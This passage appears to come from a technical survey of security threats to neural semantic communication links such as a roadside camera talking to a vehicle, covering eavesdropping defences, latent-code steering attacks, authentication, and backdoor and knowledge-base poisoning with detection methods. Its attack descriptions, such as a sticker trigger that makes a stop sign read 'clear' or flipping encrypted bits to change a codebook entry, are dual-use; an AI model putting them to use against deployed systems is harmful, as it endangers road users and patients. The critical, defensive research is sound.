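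Tang and colleagues chose concealment because a garbled picture might alert the eavesdropper, who could then start jamming. An invertible neural network hides the private code inside the code of a harmless picture without making that code longer. The receiver runs the network backwards to extract both codes. On a channel with only noise, the harmless picture lost less than 1 dB of PSNR at the receiver, and the hidden one had about the same perceptual quality as on an unprotected link. With fading, both pictures lost some PSNR.

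The eavesdroppers recovered the harmless face with a PSNR of up to 27.50 dB but never recovered the hidden, private one. But the query-based attackers had evidently trained their networks to output the harmless picture, since a network trained to output the hidden one would probably not have reproduced the harmless one so faithfully. An eavesdropper who knows about the method and obtains examples of hidden pictures could train on those instead. The hiding network serves as the key, and it is harder to replace than an ordinary key if someone steals it.

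### Training the encoder to reveal less

All these methods leave the full content to whoever can undo the scrambling. Another approach removes private content from the code, which would also restrain a curious receiver. An information bottleneck does this by training the encoder to

maximise *I*(*Z*; *Y*) − β*I*(*Z*; *X*)

where *I* is mutual information, *Z* the code, *Y* the task's correct answer and *X* the source. The code should tell the receiver as much as possible about the answer and as little as possible about everything else, and β sets the balance. For a traffic sign, the faces of passers-by can disappear at almost no cost to the task. When the private attribute helps with the task, some accuracy has to go with it.

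Guo and colleagues compared four defences. The first adds random Laplace noise to the code, for differential privacy. The second shuffles the code with a key. The third, IBAL, combines an information bottleneck with adversarial learning, which trains the encoder against a simulated attacker to make the attacker's reconstructions as bad as possible. The fourth uses vector quantisation, whose rounding discards detail. The table shows how often the receiver correctly classified CelebA faces as smiling or not, along with the resources used in training, measured on CIFAR-10.

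| Defence | Smile judged correctly | Parameters | Training time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, strongest setting | 66.7% | 3.19 million | 8.93 s |
| Shuffling with a key | 67.2% | 3.19 million | 8.79 s |
| IBAL | 69.6% | 10.91 million | 32.5 s |
| Vector quantisation | 79.9% | 12.61 million | 37.3 s |

Guo and colleagues conclude that IBAL and vector quantisation offer the best balance of privacy and performance. On CIFAR-10, both methods were clearly more accurate than noise or shuffling at signal-to-noise ratios of 8 dB and above. Below 8 dB, vector quantisation became less accurate because channel errors changed the transmitted codebook numbers.

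The comparison does not isolate how much privacy protection reduces accuracy, though, because it gives no accuracy for an unprotected link and the two winning methods use more than three times as many parameters. A receiver with the key can reverse a shuffle exactly, so shuffling should barely reduce accuracy, as with the rotation in KAP-DJSCC. The low score for shuffling probably reflects its smaller network.

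The leakage figures are no more reliable. The researchers estimated how much mutual information the attacker's reconstruction retained for one sample face. The six estimates range from 1.287 to 1.349, a spread of less than 5 percent, and the highest comes from the strongest noise, which should leak the least. The differential privacy settings are also easy to misread. A privacy budget of ε means that changing the protected input alters the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. If the strongest setting, 0.05, covered the whole picture, nobody could judge smiles correctly more than about 51 percent of the time on an equal mix of smiling and unsmiling faces. The receiver's accuracy was 66.7 percent, so the budget almost certainly covers something smaller. If it applies separately to each value in a 128-value code, the total budget is 6.4, and one picture could make a given code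 up to about 600 times as likely as another picture would.

### Training against an eavesdropper

Sagduyu and colleagues (2025) turned adversarial training into a contest between the legitimate pair and an eavesdropper. The receiver has to rebuild a picture and also classify it, while the eavesdropper only has to classify it. The two sides take turns. The eavesdropper's classifier first trains on the current codes. The encoder and the receiver's decoders then adjust to minimise

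(receiver's loss) − *w* · (eavesdropper's loss)

where *w* is the weight given to privacy. The researchers used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with Rayleigh fading on both channels and codes of 32 to 256 values.

They report the accuracies as curves. Without protection, the eavesdropper's accuracy stayed close to the receiver's, and the gap shrank to zero as the eavesdropper's channel improved. With *w* = 10 on CIFAR-10 and the receiver at 10 dB, the receiver's accuracy rose quickly during training and stayed high, while the eavesdropper's rose slowly and levelled off at a low value. The gap was largest when the eavesdropper's channel was poor. Protection reduced the receiver's PSNR by at most 0.31 dB for *w* = 1 and 1.55 dB for *w* = 10. The larger loss, which the researchers consider mild, means 43 percent more squared error.

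The result is puzzling because the eavesdropper wants the same label as the receiver, has a classifier of the same design, and faces no secret key. If both have equally good channels, an eavesdropper who copies the receiver's trained classifier must be equally accurate on average. Any gap that remains on equal channels therefore shows that the eavesdropper's training settled on a worse classifier, not that the code lacks the label. The receiver can also reconstruct the picture, so an eavesdropper with a copy of its reconstruction decoder could do the same and classify the reconstructed picture. Sagduyu and colleagues list an eavesdropper who reconstructs pictures as future work.

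In their second method, a friendly jammer adds a perturbation designed to mislead the eavesdropper's classifier, without changing the encoder. The perturbation is computed with the same gradient methods as the attacks on receivers. Computing it in several steps widened the accuracy gap between the receiver and the eavesdropper more than a single step did, though the extra steps helped less with short codes. The gap narrowed as the eavesdropper's channel improved. The perturbation had a limited effect on the receiver.

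In practice, a friendly jammer faces the same difficulties as a hostile one. Its perturbation has to reach the eavesdropper with the right phase, and an eavesdropper that doesn't transmit does not reveal its location. But the friendly jammer works with the sender, so it can know the message in advance.

### Relying on the eavesdropper's worse channel

Physical-layer secrecy uses differences between radio channels instead of a key. In the standard theory for channels with Gaussian noise, the rate of perfectly secret communication is the receiver's capacity minus the eavesdropper's. With signal-to-noise ratios of 10 dB at the receiver and 5 dB at the eavesdropper, the capacities are about 3.46 and 2.06 bits per channel use. That leaves 1.40 bits for secret messages, about 60 percent less than the receiver's capacity. If the eavesdropper is closer to the sender than the receiver is, the secret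 rate may be zero.

Some semantic designs try to stop eavesdroppers who have worse channels than the receiver by training the decoder to fail on such channels. Tang and colleagues point out that this can make the legitimate link less robust when its channel deteriorates. It also does not stop an eavesdropper from training a different decoder.

Arı, Musavian and Thomos report a more favourable result in *Does Semantic Similarity Provide Enhanced Physical Layer Security?* Their receiver does not need the exact message, only one similar enough to the original to count as having the same meaning. With 8-bit messages at 8 dB, the receiver recovered the meaning more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 80 percent when every bit had to be right. The eavesdropper, whose channel was 5 dB worse, had a very low success rate.

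Much of this difference comes from the scoring. At the similarity threshold used, 0.6, the acceptable messages are the original and the eight that differ from it by one bit. The receiver succeeds by decoding any of these nine, but the eavesdropper must match the one that the simulation picks at random. Even an eavesdropper who read every bit correctly would succeed only 11 percent of the time. In the published algorithm, both parties decode the same way, so a perfect eavesdropper would score 100 percent by the receiver's standard. The scoring also explains why the abstract and the results disagree. The abstract says higher thresholds improve security, but the results show that they make it easier for the eavesdropper to match the chosen message, because fewer messages are acceptable.

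### Why a failed eavesdropper does not prove a code safe

The amount a trained eavesdropper recovers is only a lower bound on leakage, and the true leakage can be much higher. In both experiments with faces, a stronger attack recovered more from the same link, so an engineer who had tried only the weaker attack would have underestimated the leakage.

Adversarial training can make such an error more likely, because it rewards an encoder for hiding information from the classifier it trains against, even if another classifier could recover it. Suppose a code has two numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They have the same sign if the person in the picture is ill and opposite signs if not. Neither number alone shows whether the person is ill, and a classifier that only adds up weighted inputs may do no better than guessing. A classifier that multiplies the two numbers is right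 every time. If the encoder trained only against the classifier that adds, the engineers would see an accuracy of 50 percent and conclude that the code doesn't leak whether the person is ill.

A better test would be to freeze the encoder and then train new eavesdroppers against it, using larger networks, more example pictures and outside generative models. It would also include an eavesdropper with a copy of the receiver's decoder. A claim of privacy would be disproved if any of them succeeded, but a better eavesdropper might still succeed even if they all failed.

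Some limits hold for every eavesdropper, however powerful its network. One comes from a correctly calculated privacy budget, and another comes from counting the possible messages. If a message can take only 16 values, seeing it can raise the chance of guessing a secret by at most a factor of 16. A camera that sends only the name of one of 16 signs has that guarantee. A code of 128 codebook numbers with 16 possible values each can take 2⁵¹² values, so counting gives no useful guarantee for it. However, the vehicle cannot rebuild the picture from the short message or use it for another task. The short message's protection also weakens with repetition, because two such messages together can raise the chance by a factor of up to 256.

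## Steering the receiver's interpretation by altering the message in transit

An eavesdropper who can also write to the link can replace the code the camera sends to the vehicle with a different one. The vehicle might then decode a clear road when the camera captured a stop sign. Xi and Zhu study this attack with a harmless example, in which the sender transmits a cat and the receiver decodes a tiger.

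### Why noise rarely produces a new meaning

Turning a cat into a tiger requires changing many values of the code together, because the stripes have to continue from one part of the animal to the next with matching colours and lighting. Random noise changes each value independently and breaks this consistency, which is why Xi and Zhu's noisy codes produced blurred and distorted pictures.

Random choices are very unlikely to produce another particular meaning. Suppose a code consists of 32 tokens, each chosen from 1,024 entries, and that about ten entries at each position would suit a picture of a tiger. If someone picked all the tokens at random, the chance that they all suited a tiger would be roughly 1 in 10⁶⁴.

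Better compression weakens one part of this protection. An ideal compressor wastes no codes, so every string of bits would decode to a natural picture. Random damage would then produce a believable picture of something else, with no blur to alert a viewer. An attacker who wanted a particular picture would still have to compute the right code.

### Two attacks on image codes

Xi and Zhu's first attack uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in many small steps. The attacker adds noise to the intercepted code, then uses the model to remove it, guided by a text description such as "A photo of a tiger". The result has the same form as a code from the real encoder, and the attacker sends it on in place of the original.

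The more noise the attacker adds, the less of the original scene survives. Xi and Zhu use the standard formulation but do not give their noise settings. With the usual settings, less than 1 percent of the original code's amplitude remains at the noisiest point, so the new picture would have almost nothing in common with the old one. Less noise would preserve more of the background but also more of the cat.

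The second attack needs no diffusion model. The attacker decodes the intercepted code with the same decoder as the receiver, then compares the picture with the description using CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching pictures and captions similar lists of numbers. The attack adjusts the code to

minimise over *z*′ the value 1 − cos(*p*(*g*(*z*′)), *q*)

where *p* is CLIP's list for the decoded picture and *q* its list for the description. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Gradients show how to change the code so that the picture matches the description better, and the networks themselves stay as they are.

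The earlier definition of steering required *z*′ to stay in *V*, the set of codes that pass the system's checks, but this objective has no stealth term to keep it there. Starting from a genuine code and moving in small steps may keep *z*′ in *V* in practice. Xi and Zhu don't report how far their codes moved.

All four image systems that Xi and Zhu tested turn pictures into discrete tokens, and a digital link carries only the tokens' numbers. A code adjusted by the formula will usually fall between two codebook entries, so the attacker has to round it, which can cancel a small adjustment or enlarge it. Xi and Zhu describe no rounding step, so their decoder may have received values that a real link of this kind could not deliver.

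A much simpler attack would also work if, as they expect, encoders and decoders become public standards like today's error-correcting codes. Anyone could then run the standard encoder on a real photograph of a tiger and send the result. Its statistics would be normal because the legitimate encoder produced it. The more elaborate attacks are useful mainly to someone who wants to keep part of the original picture, such as the junction behind the sign. The basic weakness has little to do with the latent space, since it is that the receiver accepts any well-formed code from anyone.

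### How strong the evidence is

Xi and Zhu tested the second attack on four image tokenizers (VQGAN, TiTok, One-D-Piece and IBQ) with 256-by-256-pixel pictures. For each tokenizer, they show examples for two descriptions, dogs and a tiger. For the diffusion attack, they show examples for six descriptions, including a ship and a green apple, but do not say which tokenizer produced them. The decoded pictures resemble the descriptions, so this kind of steering is possible.

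They give no success rate for either attack. Even if the second attack had been tried once on each of the eight combinations of tokenizer and description, and every result had been published, eight successes in eight random trials would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 69 percent. Authors normally choose their example pictures, so the published ones are even weaker evidence of how often the attack fails.

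Measuring a success rate would also require a judge independent of CLIP, because the second attack directly improves CLIP's score. People could name the decoded pictures, or a separately trained classifier could label them. Xi and Zhu say they consider receivers that output a label as well as receivers that rebuild a picture, but all their results are pictures. They have not tested whether a vehicle's classifier would classify the altered sign as the attacker intended.

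There is even less evidence for the claim that the changes are hard to detect. Xi and Zhu write in the abstract that the attacks preserve "natural latent-space distributions", and in the conclusion that they would be difficult to find with simple distributional tests, but they report no such test. A basic one would run a detector on a mixture of genuine and altered codes and measure how many altered codes it catches at a fixed false-alarm rate.

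Xi and Zhu give their attacker full read and write access to the codes in transit, which might describe a hacked relay. An attacker with a roadside transmitter would first have to block the original message. They also assume an error-free digital link, so the altered code reaches the decoder exactly as the attacker wrote it. This is a reasonable way to separate the codes' weakness from the channel's effects, but it leaves out an obstacle that a radio attacker would face.

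They also describe the second attack as suitable for real-time use but don't report how long it takes. Each adjustment requires a forward and backward pass through the decoder and CLIP. If an attack needed 100 adjustments at 10 milliseconds each, it would take one second, and a camera sending ten pictures a second would have sent ten more before the first forgery was ready. A faster computer or fewer adjustments might solve this, and a still picture gives the attacker more time than a video.

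### Steering over the radio channel

An attacker with only a transmitter can add to the camera's signal but can't remove it. The closest example of steering under this restriction comes from speech. Hua and colleagues (2025), as Xi and Zhu summarise their work, attacked speech links based on DeepSC and caused controlled transcription errors over realistic wireless channels with nearly inaudible interference. This is steering if the attacker can choose which wrong words appear. Xi and Zhu give no success rate and don't say how much of the text the attacker could control. Changing "yes" to "no" may be far easier than writing a new sentence. Inaudibility is irrelevant if the receiver turns speech directly into commands, because nobody is listening.

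For images, *Physical-layer Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Semantic Communications* describes its radio attack as input-agnostic, meaning that the attacker can prepare the interference without knowing the message. This greatly helps an attacker who wants any wrong answer. It helps less with steering, because the same interference has to move every likely message to the same meaning, and interference that works for one image may be too weak for the next or shift the signal in the wrong direction. The paper's stated aim is to cause incorrect interpretations, which doesn't require the attacker to choose one. Sagduyu and colleagues did target chosen labels in their radio attack, but only among ten digits.

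Two later papers give conflicting accounts of the attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against Shared Knowledge Interpretation in Semantic Communications* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Xi and Zhu describe perturbations of a speech link, computed with knowledge of the channel, that reduced semantic quality more than conventional jamming did. Naqvi and Sohn, in *A study on cyber attack targeted for semantic communication systems*, describe perturbations of input text aimed at an encoder that relies on shared knowledge. In their account, the attacker knows the parameters of BERT, a language model, and the test uses SNLI, a collection of English sentence pairs. Hoang and Nguyen's title fits this account of the role of shared knowledge, but does not show whether the perturbation enters before the encoder or over the air. The paper may contain both kinds of test.

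Naqvi and Sohn report that the BLEU score fell from 0.72 to 0.46 under strong perturbation and that adversarial training only partly restored performance. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts have in common. The drop is poor evidence of steering because it shows that the received text differs more from the original, but not that the receiver arrived at a meaning the attacker wanted.

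Successful steering might barely lower the BLEU score. If an attacker changes only the last word of the ten-word message "The road ahead of the next bend is now closed" to "open", the message means the opposite but still scores 0.88, well above the score after Hoang and colleagues' attack. A drop in BLEU therefore doesn't show whether an attack steered the receiver. This also applies to a jamming method by Tang, Gao and colleagues (2023) that, according to Naqvi and Sohn, reduced BLEU scores by up to 40 percent. To measure steering, researchers would have to choose a target sentence in advance and count how often the receiver produced it.

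### What an authentication tag stops

Xi and Zhu's error-free digital link is also the setting where standard cryptography works best. An attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid authentication tag for a new code, however natural the new picture looks, so an ordinary tag would expose both of Xi and Zhu's attacks and the simpler one with a real photograph. Xi and Zhu criticise existing semantic systems for lacking this protection and list lightweight cryptography as one direction for future work.

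If a message is encrypted with a stream cipher but has no authentication tag, an attacker can change selected bits without the key, because flipping an encrypted bit flips only the same bit of the decrypted message. Suppose "stop" is codebook entry 417 and "clear" is entry 96. Written as ten-bit numbers, they differ in four places. If the attacker correctly guesses that the camera sent 417 and flips those four encrypted bits, the vehicle decrypts the message as 96 and reads "clear".

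A tag also takes up space on a link designed to send very little. A picture of 32 tokens with 1,024 possible entries each needs only 40 bytes, and a common 16-byte tag adds 40 percent to it. Broadcasting adds more overhead. If a camera shared one secret key with every passing car, any of those cars could forge its messages, so the camera needs a digital signature, which only the camera can make but anyone can check. A widely used kind takes 64 bytes, more than the picture itself. One signature for every ten pictures would reduce the overhead to 16 percent. But at ten pictures a second, a car would have to wait up to a second before it could trust the first of them, and at 50 kilometres per hour it travels 14 metres in that time.

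The tag should also cover a counter or timestamp, to expose replayed codes, and the codebook's version, so that a vehicle with a different version rejects the message instead of misreading it.

Even a well-chosen authentication tag doesn't protect against a doctored sign, poisoned training data or altered shared knowledge, and an intruder who controls the camera can make it sign any code. For such reasons, Zhang, Liang and colleagues describe encryption, authentication and error control as necessary but insufficient.

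When a relay processes the message, the original tags no longer match it. In the cooperative perception case that 3GPP's requirements group accepted, the system combines features from several vehicles into one map, so whoever combines them must check the vehicles' tags and add a new one to the map. The receiving vehicle then has to trust that party as well as the cameras. An intruder who compromises it can alter the map and give the altered version a valid tag.

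Xi and Zhu mention a more ambitious scheme by Lin, Du and colleagues (2023), which records semantic transformations on a blockchain and verifies them with zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the input. It could show that a code came from the approved encoder. But the approved encoder also produces a valid code from a doctored sign, and the proof for that code would also be correct.

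### Codes that arrive changed by noise

Ordinary authentication tags don't work on analogue codes, because noise always changes the values. *A Secure and Efficient Distributed Semantic Communication System* (2024) proposes a signature mechanism for "lossy semantics" to guarantee the integrity and authenticity of messages that change in transit. Any such mechanism has to distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, and the size of a change is not a reliable way to tell them apart.

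The earlier example of semantic jamming shows why. In it, noise moved an unaltered code of 400 values by about 20 units. Suppose a noise-tolerant check accepts any code within 22 units of the one the sender authenticated. It will reject about one unaltered message in 400. If the signal has three times the power of the noise, an unrelated code typically lies 49 units away, so the check easily catches an attacker who replaces the whole message. But the nearest boundary between two meanings was only 4 units away. Shifting the code that far raises its typical distance from the authenticated code to 20.4 units, and the check rejects only about one such message in 75.

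Randomised smoothing, which Zhang, Liang and colleagues include among the defences with a mathematical guarantee, can deal with the smallest pushes. The receiver makes many copies of the received code, adds fresh noise to each, and takes the most common reading. If it adds noise of standard deviation 1 to 1,000 copies and reads them all as "stop", then, with 99.9 percent confidence, no push shorter than about 2.5 units can have changed the most common reading. The tolerance check catches a push of 12 units about 95 percent of the time. Neither method gives much protection between those two lengths. Classifying a thousand copies of every message also takes time and energy that a vehicle may not have.

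Sending the critical part digitally would avoid some of this difficulty. The camera could transmit the name of the sign as a few authenticated bits and the picture as an analogue code. An attacker could still alter the picture, but this would not mislead a vehicle that acted on the name. This works only for facts that the designers anticipated the vehicle would need.

### Checking whether the meaning makes sense

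Semantic consistency checks compare a message's content with other information. For example, a vehicle could compare the decoded sign with the previous picture, a map or a second camera's picture. Xi and Zhu recommend such checks but do not test any. A picture of a tiger in place of a junction would fail almost all of them. A picture in which only the sign has changed would still closely match the previous one, and might fail only a comparison with a map that lists a stop sign there. A second camera helps if its message takes another route, because an attacker who has hacked a relay that carries both messages can change them to agree.

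The receiver can also test a code by decoding it, encoding the resulting picture and comparing the new code with the original. A genuine code should come back nearly unchanged, apart from the effects of compression, but one that gradient steps have pushed into an unusual region may not. This check might catch a careless version of Xi and Zhu's second attack, but it would do little against a code that the public encoder made from a photograph the attacker chose.

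Even an accurate check produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. A camera that sends ten codes a second sends 864,000 a day. If the check rejects one genuine code in a thousand, it raises 864 false alarms daily. If an attacker alters ten codes that day and the check catches nine, only about 1 percent of the alarms are real. The vehicle could wait for three failures in a row before responding, which would almost eliminate false alarms if they occurred independently. They probably don't, since one odd shadow can affect every picture for several minutes. Waiting for three pictures also gives the attacker 0.3 seconds.

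Few studies have measured how well consistency checks work on semantic links. Zhou and colleagues tested the ROME detector, but it looks for jamming, and an altered code on a digital link contains none. Zhang, Liang and colleagues warn about brittle detectors, but they base the warning on experience with AI systems in general. Researchers still need to give an attacker on a semantic link a copy of the consistency check and count how many steered messages still pass.

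A strict check can also reject accurate messages that disagree with expectations, which are often the ones most worth sending. Suppose the map and the last picture both show a clear road beyond the bend, but the camera now detects a fallen tree. A check based on the map and the last picture will reject the camera's report.

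## Steering through training data and shared knowledge

An attacker can steer the vehicle's interpretation without altering any message in transit. If the attacker has already altered the decoder or the knowledge it relies on, the vehicle decodes the camera's unmodified code into a different meaning, and the code's authentication tag is still valid.

### How a backdoor enters a model

A backdoor links a trigger to an output of the attacker's choice. Suppose the trigger is a small yellow sticker and the chosen output is "clear". The attacker copies some training pictures of stop signs, adds the sticker to the copies and labels them "clear". The engineers don't notice, and train the system to

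minimise (1 − *p*) · E[ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*)] + *p* · E[ℓ(*F*(*x* + τ), *t*)]

where *p* is the poisoned share of the training data, τ the trigger and *t* the chosen output. A large network can make both averages small at once, because it only has to learn the sticker as one more cue. An engineer who tests the result on ordinary pictures measures the first average and never sees the second. If the network reads 95 percent of clean signs correctly with or without the backdoor, even a million clean test pictures will not reveal it.

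Someone checking the training labels by hand might notice a stop sign labelled "clear". Clean-label attacks avoid this risk by using correct labels. *Security and Privacy of Digital Twins for Advanced Manufacturing*, a 2024 survey, describes one that relies on feature collisions. In the traffic-sign example, the attacker would slightly alter a picture of a clear road so that the network's internal features for it resemble those of a stop sign. Training on this picture shifts the boundary between the two meanings, making the network more likely to read a stop sign as "clear".

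*A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* lists changing the model directly as the other main way to plant a backdoor. Checking the data does not help against this attack, which the supplier of a trained encoder could carry out without poisoning any data.

### From false labels to missing objects

In *Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-Driven Semantic Communications to Backdoor (Trojan) Attacks* (2022), Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues showed early on that backdoors work on semantic links. They added triggers to some training samples, switched those samples to a target label, and later activated the backdoor by sending samples with the trigger. They describe the effect on unpoisoned samples as limited.

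The attack worked better when a larger share of the training data was poisoned. It also worked better with a higher signal-to-noise ratio and more channel uses, because a link that preserves more of the picture also preserves more of the trigger.

Zhou, Hu and Qian (2024) targeted the reconstruction instead of the label. *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025) reports that they used a pattern on the input image to make the receiver reconstruct manipulated symbols. The 2025 paper moves the trigger from the image to the radio channel. Its example is a medical link that hides a tumour in the reconstructed scan but reproduces normal scans faithfully, and it considers such attacks more dangerous than wrong labels. One reason to agree is that a false image misleads every person or system that uses it, including a doctor who would have overruled a wrong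 label.

The backdoor in *CSBA*, designed for connected vehicles, acts when the transmitted picture contains a certain kind of object, so the attacker doesn't need to add a pattern. That object disappears from the recovered picture while the rest stays unchanged. *A Survey on Semantic Communications in Internet of Vehicles* gives traffic signs as an example of such an object. For the roadside camera, the stop sign itself would be the trigger. The attacker would never have to visit the junction but couldn't choose when the attack happens. An engineer who compared a few recovered pictures of stop signs with the originals would discover the attack, though a rare trigger is harder to find by testing. *CSBA* reports that the attack was effective and stealthy across various channel conditions and attack ratios.

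Most of these backdoors produce one fixed result. *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor Against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) calls such attacks monomorphic and proposes a polymorphic alternative based on poisoning intensity.

Attackers can also tamper with training in vehicle networks. *Trustworthy Semantic Communication for Vehicular Networks* (2025) notes that vehicles typically train their encoders and decoders through federated learning. Each vehicle trains on its own data and shares only the changes to its model, so nobody else sees the pictures behind an update. If a server averages the updates of 100 vehicles equally, one malicious vehicle has 1 percent of the influence. To make the full change to the shared model, the attacker has to scale up that vehicle's update a hundredfold, which makes it easy to spot.

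*On the Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Peer-to-Peer Semantic Vehicular Networks* (He et al., 2025) studies backdoors in networks without a central server, where vehicles exchange updates directly. If a vehicle averages its model with one neighbour's, that neighbour has half of the influence over the result. A malicious neighbour therefore has to exaggerate its update only twofold to offset the averaging, and no server compares that update with 99 others.

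### A trigger on a shared radio channel

*Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, June 2026) tests a backdoor that responds to a radio signal. Two transmitters send CIFAR-10 pictures at the same time on the same channel, so the receiver gets the sum of their signals. For each transmitter, the receiver has one decoder that rebuilds the picture and another that names its class. The attacker wants to control the label for transmitter 2 without affecting the results for transmitter 1.

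The trigger is a random waveform that is 100 channel uses long and stays the same during and after training. The attacker poisons each training update with a fixed probability. A poisoned update adds the trigger to the received signal and trains the label decoder for transmitter 2 to output the target class. It still trains the picture decoder to rebuild the correct picture, so the picture looks right even when its label is wrong.

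The plotted success rates stay high over a broad range of trigger powers and poisoning probabilities and fall when either becomes small. Accuracy without the trigger fell by only 0.07 percent and PSNR by about 0.12 dB, averaged over both transmitters and all settings. That average includes the weakest attacks, which had the least effect to conceal, so clean accuracy at the settings where the attack worked best would be better evidence of stealth.

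The decoder assigned transmitter 1 the target label about 10 percent of the time, which Sagduyu and colleagues interpret as the level of random guessing and as proof that the attack is selective. But each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a perfectly accurate decoder and one that the trigger had reduced to guessing would both choose the target class about 10 percent of the time. The result shows that the trigger didn't steer transmitter 1's labels toward the target, but not that those labels stayed correct while the trigger was being transmitted.

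With the backdoor, the attacker no longer has to reach the receiver with the right phase, which is one of the main obstacles to over-the-air attacks. The trigger went through random fading during training, so the receiver learned to recognise it whatever its phase. Timing still matters, because success fell to about the level of guessing when the trigger arrived at a different offset from the one in training. Training with several random offsets largely solved this. With a trigger at a tenth of the signal's power and a poisoning probability of 0.1, training over five offsets kept 94.6 percent of the original success rate, and training over ten kept 91.5 percent.

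A poisoned update requires a false label, so the attacker needs influence over the labels or the training program as well as a transmitter. If someone only transmitted the waveform during training and the labels stayed correct, the receiver would learn to ignore the waveform. The researchers' own defence trains the receiver this way.

### Poisoned knowledge bases

An attacker can change the knowledge base that the networks use without altering the networks themselves. *A Survey on Digital Twins* (2023) gives the example of a message about apples sent to a digital twin, a running computer model of a physical object or system. If an attacker has filled the knowledge base with information about digital products, the twin will probably interpret "apple" as the company.

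The information an attacker adds can all be true. Suppose a decoder judges the likely meaning of "apple" by counting entries in its knowledge base, which holds 30 about the fruit and 10 about the company. The rest of the message favours the fruit by four to one, so the combined odds are twelve to one for the fruit. The attacker then adds 170 accurate entries about the company's phones and computers. The company now has 180 entries to the fruit's 30, which makes the combined odds three to two for the company, and the decoder chooses the wrong meaning. Checking each new entry would reveal no error, because the attacker changed how common each meaning is in the base. Real decoders weigh knowledge in more complicated ways, but any system that learns from frequency may have this weakness.

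Attackers can also corrupt stored facts, which many systems keep in a knowledge graph. *Cognitive Network Digital Twins*, a survey of digital twins that manage communication networks, warns that an attacker may insert, delete or alter facts in this graph, such as a dependency between two components. Suppose an attacker adds the false fact that a backup link depends on the main link. When the main link fails, the twin treats the backup as failed too and sends traffic by a slow detour, even though every measurement it received was correct. The survey warns that one manipulation may spread faster than an operator can react, because such a twin acts on the network as well as observing it.

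Han and colleagues (2025) studied this threat in *Manipulating Digital Twin Networks by Poisoning Semantic Knowledge Base*. *Securing Distributed Network Digital Twin Systems Against Model Poisoning Attacks* (2024) covers a related attack, in which malicious participants alter model parameters instead of stored facts. How far an error spreads depends partly on how the twins share what they learn. In that paper's system, local twins are combined into a global one by a weighted mean and the result is sent back to every twin, so a single corrupted contribution reaches all of them.

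Zhang, Liang and colleagues warn that poisoned knowledge can bias both ends of a link, since the encoder uses it to select what to send and the decoder uses it to fill in the rest. This is true of facts that neither end can check. When the sender can observe the fact, however, poisoning both copies may do less harm than poisoning one. Suppose the camera transmits only what differs from the shared base. The lane beyond the bend is closed, and an attacker has changed the entry to "open" in both copies. The camera detects a closed lane, which differs from its copy, so it sends a correction. If the attacker changes only the vehicle's copy, the camera's observation matches its own copy, so it sends nothing and the vehicle fills in "open".

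### When both versions are sound

Desynchronisation can cause the same mistake even if no entry in either knowledge base is wrong. *A Survey on Semantic Communication Networks* treats it as a separate attack from poisoning, in which attackers disrupt network connections, for example, so that the two ends hold inconsistent knowledge. Suppose a road authority renumbers its codebook:

| Codebook entry | Meaning in version 7 | Meaning in version 8 |
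|---|---|---|
| 212 | Lane closed | Lane open |
| 305 | Lane open | Lane closed |

The camera has version 8 of the codebook, detects a closed lane and sends 305. A vehicle that still has version 7 decodes 305 as "lane open", even though both codebooks are correct, the authority signed both, and the number arrived without error.

An attacker can cause this simply by keeping the update from reaching the vehicle, for instance by jamming the download. The attacker forges nothing, so the evidence is just a late update, which is common. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 vehicles and 2 percent miss each update because of flat batteries, poor reception or long parking. That is 200 vehicles on average, with a standard deviation of 14 if the misses are independent. An attacker who blocks the update for five more vehicles raises the expected number to 205, which is well within normal variation. Even an investigator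 who knows that five of the 205 were attacked has only a 2.4 percent chance of picking one of them at random.

The location of the late vehicles might be more informative than their number. If all five usually drive past the same junction, an attack becomes more plausible, but so does a faulty base station nearby. The investigator would have to look for traces of jamming.

Systems that keep learning make the problem harder because their knowledge has no clear boundary between versions. *Cognitive Network Digital Twins* notes that genuine drift and deliberate poisoning both appear as a change in the data. *CoCoChain*, a protocol for exchanging sensor data between vehicles, must also handle both poisoned concepts and ordinary drift from protocol updates and sensor changes.

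If every message carries an authenticated version number, the vehicle rejects 305 instead of misreading it, but it still doesn't know whether the lane is open. The attacker has degraded the task by blocking the update, instead of steering the interpretation. Vehicles could reduce this harm by keeping the last few versions, provided the sender knows which versions the vehicle can read.

Designers can also avoid giving old numbers new meanings. If version 8 had kept the meanings of 212 and 305 and used new numbers for new meanings, an outdated vehicle would at worst receive a number it couldn't decode. This works for a hand-made list of road messages but is much harder for a learned codebook, because retraining can slightly shift the meaning of every entry.

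### Finding and removing backdoors

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems* (2025) looks for poisoned samples by comparing the semantic features of samples and flagging those that deviate by more than a threshold. It reports high accuracy and recall at various poisoning ratios. The defender needs some samples known to be clean to establish what is normal. A detector that examines only the input would also have difficulty with *CSBA*, because a picture of a stop sign is ordinary. Comparing each training input with its intended output would be more promising, because the sign is missing from the output.

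An engineer can also search the finished model for a trigger. For each possible label, the engineer computes the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to most inputs. A label with a backdoor should need an unusually small pattern. The search requires access to the model's parameters, so a customer who receives a sealed decoder has to trust the supplier. It also requires a short list of outputs to test, such as a classifier's labels, so it doesn't work on a picture decoder.

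Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. The 2024 survey of manufacturing twins describes it as removing redundant neurons, then retraining the rest to recover performance. It can work because a backdoor often uses neurons that clean inputs hardly activate. The defender has to trust the data used for pruning and retraining, and an attacker who expects pruning can try to put the backdoor in neurons that the task needs. On a semantic link, pruning the camera's encoder may also change its codes, so engineers would have to check that every vehicle can still decode them.

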